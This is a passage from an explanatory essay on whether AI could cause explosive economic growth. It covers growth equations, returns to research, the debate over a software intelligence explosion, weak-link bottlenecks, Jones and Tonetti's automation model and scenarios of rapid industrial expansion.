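Growth could also take a very long time to get that fast. An economy that began with capital worth 3.5 years of output, saved 25 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to depreciation each year would still be growing only about 8 percent a year after 70 years. A small land share makes fast growth possible, but reaching it within a lifetime still requires cheap machines. Research could restore the acceleration, because d + r would be 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27, well above 1.

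The share of income going to land might not stay constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, landowners would take a growing share, and the shortage of land would eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu ask how soon that could happen. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If they had to expand in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would use up the rest in about 16 years. That is long enough to count as explosive growth, but the pace could not last for generations.

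They also try a more general argument. World growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the early farming era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. They settle on a lower probability, between 10 and 33 percent, partly because the known limits are still some way off and partly because a fast-growing AI workforce could produce a burst of growth anyway. Both estimates rest on a single past bottleneck, which is very little evidence.

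### Whether people would save enough

The calculations so far mostly hold saving at 25 percent. In an economy with no human workers, where capital is worth 0.7 years of output, that rate may be too low. The owners of capital would receive all the income and earn a return of more than 130 percent a year, so $100 invested today would be worth about $238 in a year.

High returns can also lead people to save less, since they can get rich without saving much. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating while machines keep improving. Saving would fall that fast only if people quickly became ever less willing to postpone spending as they got richer. Automation also moves income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income,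 but much of that capital might belong to retired people who want to spend it.

According to Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the world economy has two modes of growth. In the slow mode, people's impatience sets the return on capital. In the fast mode, the world's total wealth limits how much people can invest, no matter how patient they are or how high the return is.

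The AI industry is still small enough to grow without hitting that limit. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues, and at that pace 7 million digital workers would become 700 million in under four years. But spending has to grow quickly too. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Four more years of that growth would take it to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP in 2024. Before spending got that high, the AI workforce could keep growing at the same pace only if hardware became much cheaper or the whole economy grew with it.

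Saving also has to turn into investment. Moll and Imas show that a modified version of the textbook model, with ordinary parameter values, produces a short-term growth explosion. They doubt the assumptions behind it, including that firms will invest and that someone will buy what they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise a related objection to their own argument. When the human population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same things. AI workers don't buy consumer goods, so the extra output has to go to the existing population, and each person has to want far more or far better goods. They answer that rich people already consume many times as much as the average person, and that raising everyone to that standard would multiply output by a large factor using only existing technology. They concede that growth beyond that point would be much harder if AI couldn't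 also speed up research.

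## Growth when machines do the research

With more machines, an economy can make more of what it already makes. Better machines and new kinds of goods require new ideas, which until recently only people could produce, so the number of researchers limited how fast technology improved. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that many leading AI researchers expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because it could automate its own research. Investment would then increase the supply of researchers just as it increases the supply of other machines.

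### How research becomes technology

Growth theory usually describes research with the equation

dA/dt = S^λ·A^φ

where A is the level of technology and S is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the next advance. (Here φ is the whole exponent on A, whereas in the formula for a Type II explosion the exponent was 1+φ.) If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year.

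Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of S^λ/A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if the top and the bottom grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of research input must equal 1−φ times the growth of technology. Technology then grows r times as fast as research input, where

r = λ/(1−φ)

This ratio is the returns to research, the same r that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort had risen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms, while the results per researcher had fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity in chips fell 7 percent a year, and the pattern in farming is similar, with the number of researchers rising as growth in crop yields slowed (Conversable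 Economist, 2020). For the US economy as a whole, with λ set to 1, they estimate 1−φ at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Research input then has to grow 3.1 percent a year to raise TFP by 1 percent a year, and doubling technology takes 8.6 times as much cumulative research.

Research can still have high returns when ideas get harder to find, though. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of 35 percent a year, while research effort grew about 7 percent a year, so each doubling of research brought about five doublings of density. An r of 5 for chips and 0.32 for the whole economy can both be right, and much of the disagreement about explosive growth is about which fields AI would speed up.

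### Machines in the laboratory, people everywhere else

If machines do all the research and an economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, research input grows with output. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth then explodes if r plus the share of output due to accumulable inputs is above 1. If people still do the production, the sum is only 0.72, and each doubling of capital and research raises output by 65 percent. If machines also did enough of the production to raise the share to an illustrative 0.9, the sum would be 1.22 and the same doubling would raise output by 133 percent.

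So with the economy-wide r, automating all research and nothing else would not cause an explosion or even raise long-run growth very much. If population and the number of human researchers both grow 1 percent a year, these numbers give long-run output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines do the research and their number grows with output, the rate is 2.1 percent. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review that automated research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. They think the outcome depends on how well automated research works in parallel.

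But this arithmetic uses a single rate of improvement for all technology. AI would start with software and chips, where returns to research have been much higher, and progress there makes further automated research cheaper.

### Software, chips and the money to pay for them

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which advances in one field speed up research in others. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

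Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider everything that accumulates, such as software, chips and data, and use a matrix to show how much faster each one accumulates, in percent, when another is 1 percent larger. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an increase, is above 1. If software is the only thing in the network and machines do all the research, the condition is that r for software is above 1.

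With two fields the sum is easy to do by hand. Assume that the number of automated researchers is proportional to the efficiency of software times the performance of chips, and that machines have a weight of f in the research of each field, with people making up the rest. Progress accelerates if

f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) > 1

Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips. Automating all software research gives 0.8, so progress fades. Automating 5 percent of chip research as well adds 0.25, and the total of 1.05 is enough to keep progress from fading. A field with high returns can therefore matter a great deal even if people still do nearly all the research in it.

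Davidson and colleagues get a result like this from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity (a Type II explosion) within six years. The result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation advances fast enough. But the six years begin only once software research is fully automated, and the simulation can't predict when that will happen.

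The loops also differ in speed, and the slower ones are more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on an earlier stage of the same mathematical work, gives rough odds that each loop could do so without the others: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. A company can put better software to work almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

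### Whether software can speed up its own progress

If r for software is above 1, progress could accelerate without any new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of r from several kinds of software.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
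| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI models, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Most central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1.

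In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast AI could improve if machines did all AI research and nothing else slowed progress. The group includes the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With an r of about 1.4, the group calculates that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

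That timetable depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Most models of research cap λ at 1. Lowering it to 1 and keeping r the same stretches the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast. The bigger risk is that r itself is wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing capacity was growing rapidly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

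Tadepalli objects that r lumps together two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. An explosion needs fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability, because efficiency gains alone would leave research held up by the tasks AI can't do, while capability gains alone would spread the same computing over more tasks.

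Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 in tests by the evaluation group METR. Each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. This seems fast enough, although the estimate assumes that research at an AI company resembles a set of 96 test tasks. The case for efficiency is less clear, because it has grown at a continuous rate of 92 percent a year while research labour grew at 86 percent, which gives returns of 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

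Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep itself going. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. Efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so they take r to be 1. Each tripling of efficiency would then have to triple research effort to keep the loop going, which means each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

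Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers came to estimate that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain. Even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and productivity on engineering tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon. Chan and colleagues agree.

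### Experiments need chips and time

Most ideas for improving AI have to be tested with experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its models. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers might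 get better at it. But some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive but would address the question directly.

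The time each turn of the loop takes is a separate limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that someone has to build an improved system before it can start on the next one. Progress can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time per turn shrinks towards zero. If each turn takes a fixed time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. This makes a Type I explosion easier to achieve than the usual equations suggest, and a Type II explosion harder.

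In the timetable from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more, so training time could limit the pace by then. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, though nobody knows how much either would help.

### Faster discovery and slower output

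AI has already taken over much of the routine work of AI research. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent of the approved code at Anthropic, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent. Chan and colleagues report these figures, which measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the field advances. At OpenAI, GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

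AI can also do some of the work that takes judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, although workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

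AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics too, but mathematics may be close to the best case. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same is true of much programming. In biology, feedback comes from experiments, which are slow, expensive and often ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could keep accelerating while the rest of the economy changed slowly. The researchers expect breakthroughs in mathematics and some areas of chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

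A proof also adds almost nothing to GDP when it appears. Someone has to find a use for it, then develop, build and sell a product. A new material needs a supply chain and a new drug needs trials and approval, and faster thinking shortens only part of that work.

Even if all research sped up at once, the low economy-wide r would limit the effect. Suppose TFP is growing 1 percent a year when research input jumps tenfold in every field, then resumes its old growth rate. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, TFP would grow about 9 percent in the first year but only 3 percent in the tenth. Growth would eventually return to 1 percent, with TFP about 2.1 times as high as it would have been otherwise.

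Research input would have to keep multiplying to sustain anything faster. With a constant workforce and capital's exponent at 0.4, output growth of 30 percent a year requires TFP growth of 18 percent, and therefore growth of about 56 percent a year in research input across the whole economy. The world's AI computing capacity is growing much faster, more than tripling each year. If AI could do every kind of research, there would be enough machine researchers for as long as spending on chips could keep rising. But economists have tested the idea equation only against growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are.

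## How tasks that stay human hold growth back

Suppose a hospital gets software that reads any scan instantly and costs nothing. The hospital can treat only a few more patients, because surgeons still have to operate and nurses still have to turn people in their beds. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links", because they limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after one seal failed. Weak links are the main reason many growth economists expect AI to change growth slowly, even if they accept that machines may eventually do almost everything.

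### When half of all work becomes free

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), determines how tight the limit is. If α is the weight of each task and X is the amount of it that gets done, output is

Y = (sum of α·X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ above 1, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output unlimited. With σ below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula is easy to use. For two kinds of task with equal weight,

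Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

With one unit each of X₁ and X₂, output is one unit. If machines then do an unlimited amount of X₁ at no cost, its term disappears and output doubles to 2. The people who used to do that work can move to the other half of the tasks, which doubles X₂ and raises output to 4.

Most of this gain comes early. In the table, workers get more and more productive at half of the tasks, while their productivity at the other half doesn't change.

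| Productivity in the improving half | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if workers move | Share of workers and spending in the improving half after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3% |
| unlimited | 2 | 4 | 0% |

The last column shows the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly. The improving half gets so cheap that people spend less on it even though they get far more of it, so each further improvement applies to a smaller part of the economy. When workers are free to move, the first tenfold improvement adds about 130 percent to output, the second adds 43 percent and the third adds 14 percent.

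Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of US business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The rise in the 1990s shows that spending on a fast-improving input can grow as a share of income for some years while its price falls, as spending on AI is doing now.

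An economy with weak links can still grow explosively for a while if automation is fast enough, even though those links limit how high output can go. If output quadruples over 5 years, growth averages 32 percent a year. Over 10 years it averages 15 percent, and over 20 years 7 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same arithmetic for their hundredfold rise from automating 90 percent of tasks.

The size of the gain depends on how much of the economy becomes free. If unlimited productivity arrives in tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of

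(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer, or 4 percent if the people and machines that now produce it moved to other work. This calculation covers only the tasks software does today. Software that took over work that people do now would raise s, and most of the gains people expect from AI would come that way.

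Jones and Tonetti also try a larger case, in which AI does unlimited amounts of all the work people do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth if nobody changes jobs, and by about 48 percent if the displaced half of the workforce takes up the remaining human tasks just as productively. The result is very sensitive to σ. Even if nobody changes jobs, output rises 50 percent at a σ of 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75.

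### Steady growth from a shrinking list of human tasks

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. Their model explains how that process could continue for so long without speeding growth up. Neither people nor machines get better at any particular task. Growth comes from handing tasks over to machines, which leaves the same number of workers to concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and investment keeps pace, output per person grows at the rate

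x/(1−σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth. This can continue indefinitely, because there is always another 1 percent of what is left. The labour share can also stay steady. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to owners of machines, but as machines become more abundant, the tasks they already do get cheaper and account for a smaller share of spending.

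In this model, automating 99 percent of tasks still leaves growth dependent on the last 1 percent. Explosive growth becomes possible if machines take over every task, in research as well as production. Research also has weak links. Computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but Jones points out that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

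In theory, then, growth can explode, but only at the end of automation. Estimating how far away that is requires measuring how fast machines take over tasks, a rate that Aghion and colleagues assumed.

### Dating seventy years of automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure it for the US economy since 1950. In their model a firm does each task with either people or machines, whichever costs less. It switches to machines at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Growth in TFP is then

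baseline improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and gains that apply to every task, and the machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

Most of the numbers come from official statistics, but no agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

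With σ at 0.3, automating tasks at that pace should raise the effective productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. The measured increase was 2.3 percent, which leaves a baseline of about zero (−0.1 percent). For TFP to have grown 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened, however good those machines became.

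Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the result depends heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could explain nearly all of TFP growth. Lowering σ to 0.1 changes the result less, since 57 percent of growth would still have depended on automation after 1950. The headline figures have also changed. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points or more. In a talk that February, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they attributed about half of past growth to automation.

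### An explosion in slow motion

The second half of the paper simulates the future. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop at two speeds.

If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075 in the March version. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

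Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for whether the loop accelerates without limit. If x is the initial pace of automation in percent a year, it does so when

(0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

is greater than 1. The 0.5 is the percentage by which they assume people improve at their tasks each year, and the 3 is initial output growth. The historical pattern, with x at 1.7, gives almost exactly 1. The computer industry's pace of about 4 gives 2. The slow result is therefore close to a boundary. With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the historical pace would give 1.3, and growth would eventually explode. Even just below the boundary, the long-run growth rate in their model is 19 percent a year. The economy approaches it so slowly that for the next 75 years it hardly matters whether machines will ever do every task.

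If people always have to do some share of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But the economy could become much richer first. Suppose machines go from doing 81 percent of tasks, as they do today, to 95 percent, and can do unlimited amounts of them. In the March version of the model, concentrating everyone on the remaining 5 percent multiplies income by 6.7, and unlimited machine work adds another 26 percent, so people end up about 8.5 times as rich. Getting there would take growth of 31 percent a year over 8 years, or 5.5 percent a year over 40 years.

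The simulations have also changed with each version. In the slow case, the income gain by 2060 was 19 percent in Jones's February slides, 13 percent in the March paper and 15 percent in his May slides. In the fast case, which the May slides call "Moore's Law everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on chips, growth now reaches 13 percent in 2040 instead of just under 10. Income rises from 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 to 23.5 times in 2050, which implies average growth of roughly 25 percent a year. Since growth is still accelerating, it passes 30 percent before 2050. Jones and Tonetti released the latest version of the paper on November 23, 2026.

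The best-known argument for slow growth includes a scenario in which growth becomes explosive within 25 years. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. In his published essay, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to the author's note, he has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026. The company approached him after he had finished the essay.

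### Whether the past is a guide to the last tasks

Economists have estimated σ only from past technology. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how readily firms swap labour for capital, including a review of many estimates, whose preferred value is 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also swap labour for capital by automating more tasks. But in every study, people did a large part of the work and machines did a fixed range of tasks, and nobody has data from an economy in which machines can learn most jobs.

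*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) extends this objection to the parameters for research. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, although AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. It also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent the software loop, in which AI speeds up its own development. These gaps make the forecast less certain but don't show how far off it is. The essay also concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

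Firms might also reorganise work around a bottleneck. Dockers once loaded ships piece by piece, until shipping containers removed most of that task without making anyone faster at it. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but in a real economy, whoever relieved the tightest bottleneck would earn the most, so research should move towards it. However, inventors have always had this incentive, and US growth still stayed near 2 percent a year. To raise growth above that rate, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove as well as more profitable to remove.

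Tools can also help people with the tasks they keep, but the model assumes that a machine either does a task alone or has no part in it. Jones and Tonetti relied on introspection to choose the 0.5 percent figure for human improvement. If AI assistants made nurses and electricians 3 percent more productive every year, growth could continue at 3 percent even if machines never replaced them. That would avoid the most pessimistic outcome, but growth would still be far from explosive.

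The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its dates. The blogger argues that σ stops mattering once none of the remaining weak links are human, because an economy can build more of everything else. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that seem likely to need people for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow, and growth to reach 30 percent or more a year by 2040. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from machines that can learn many kinds of task.

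The evidence for that date comes mostly from tasks done at a computer, such as METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later most drivers are still human. The comparison may exaggerate the delay because those cars did not use general-purpose learning, although they also had only one task to master.

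The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Bayesian Investor puts growth at 30 percent by 2040, and Jones's fast case reaches that rate in the following decade. Both differ far more from the slow case, in which automation continues at its old pace. AI has already exceeded that pace in software and mathematics, but no one yet knows whether it will do so in hospitals, kindergartens and building sites.

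### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas summarize the practical obstacles as five assumptions, all of which they think must hold for AI to produce double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. Spending stays high on whatever AI automates, instead of shifting to messy jobs, to services that people want from another person, or to scarce physical inputs.
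3. Firms invest in the new production and somebody buys it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The arithmetic shows that growth can reach 30 percent a year without all five. With Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 machine workers, growth would be about 30 percent a year without any new technology. In the example with two halves of the economy, spending moves away from the automated half completely, yet output still grows 32 percent a year if the change takes five years. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger for growth that lasts beyond such a burst.

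The replies to Jones and Tonetti mostly concern automation and research. General-purpose robots would make fast, economy-wide automation plausible and would take over many messy jobs. Research aimed at bottlenecks would also help with those jobs, and self-improving AI is directly relevant to explosive technology growth. None of the replies covers who would invest and who would buy.

They also don't deal with services that people want from another person. Bayesian Investor answers that such services aren't needed to expand production. That may be true for building factories and data centres, but GDP counts whatever people spend money on. If goods become cheap and people spend most of their income on live music and human carers, slow improvement in those services will hold down measured growth even while factories multiply.

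Weak links make the cyber assumption more important than it looks, because damage to one essential task can stop all the others. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The 68 percent assumes a σ of 0.2, which Bayesian Investor had found in the paper by July. At 0.5 the loss would be 8 percent. The exact figure therefore means little, and people would find ways around a failure within days or weeks, but the loss is larger than the gain at both values. Jones concludes that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers sooner, for example if someone used it to hack the financial system.

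Bayesian Investor agrees that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but expects most of them to be scarce physical inputs such as energy rather than human labour. If that is right, growth will depend on how fast the economy can build power stations, factories and robots.

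## How fast factories, robots and power supply could multiply

An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years. Unless it gets much more out of the same equipment, its stock of factories, power stations and machines has to double about as fast. Companies have doubled production of single products that quickly, but no country has done so across its whole economy.

### How long equipment takes to earn its own cost

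Suppose a $1 billion factory makes machinery and, after paying for steel, power and other inputs, adds $500 million of value a year. That covers the cost of a second factory in two years. If the owners put each new machine to work as soon as it is built, capacity doubles in about 1.4 years, because the new machines help build the next ones.

The time equipment takes to earn back its price varies enormously. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, and so earns back its price in six weeks. A solar farm takes about 14 years, at illustrative prices of $1,000 per kilowatt of panels and 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 1,800 hours of full output a year. An economy could still double its power supply much sooner, because other industries can make the panels, but power would take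 up a lot of its investment.

Six weeks is also not a doubling time for robots, because a robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if suppliers have the mines, motor plants and chip factories to make its parts. Binder accounts for these suppliers with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment each industry owns. Assuming that machines do all the labour, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which these industries could expand together. Physical output doubles roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result.

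This is a maximum for an economy that makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. If half of output goes to people instead, output doubles in 20 months, which is still growth of about 50 percent a year. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder also measures physical quantities rather than GDP, which could grow much more slowly.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand for existing kinds of goods could therefore absorb about nine years of growth at 30 percent, provided that the people who want the goods can pay for them.

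### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note. They expect it to start after AI has taken over thinking work, because data on physical tasks are scarce and building a factory takes longer than training an AI model.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras and microphones, advises each worker and plans whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Together these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. They base the productivity guesses on existing differences. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and top firms about three times the average. But more and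 better workers also need more equipment. If buildings and machines stayed the same, output would rise closer to sevenfold under the textbook production function.

Robots take over the physical work in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

- US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it took about two years to produce the value of its own equipment. Better management by AI might halve that or more.
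- A $100,000 humanoid that works three shifts, twice as well as an average $40,000-a-year labourer, earns its cost in five months. Having to build new factories quickly stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

Their main text puts the doubling time on the order of a year, while their appendix puts it at "a few years". The difference matters because doubling every three years means growth of only 26 percent a year, which is short of 30 percent. Both methods assume that nearly all output goes into more machines. By the accumulation formula used earlier, an economy with manufacturing's ratio of capital to output and 5 percent depreciation would have to reinvest 73 percent of its output to grow 30 percent a year.

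Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from cost trends in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months, so on paper infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. But those cost trends mostly come from industries that grew over decades, and nobody knows whether engineers could learn as much from each doubling if doublings came every few months.

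The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things atom by atom. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. The animals show that complex things can copy themselves that fast, but the machines would also have to make other goods, such as cars and power stations.

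### The fastest growth on record

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a product. The table lists some of them alongside other fast expansions. The figures for consumer goods and solar panels come from Davidson and Hadshar, and those for China from Erdil and Besiroglu.

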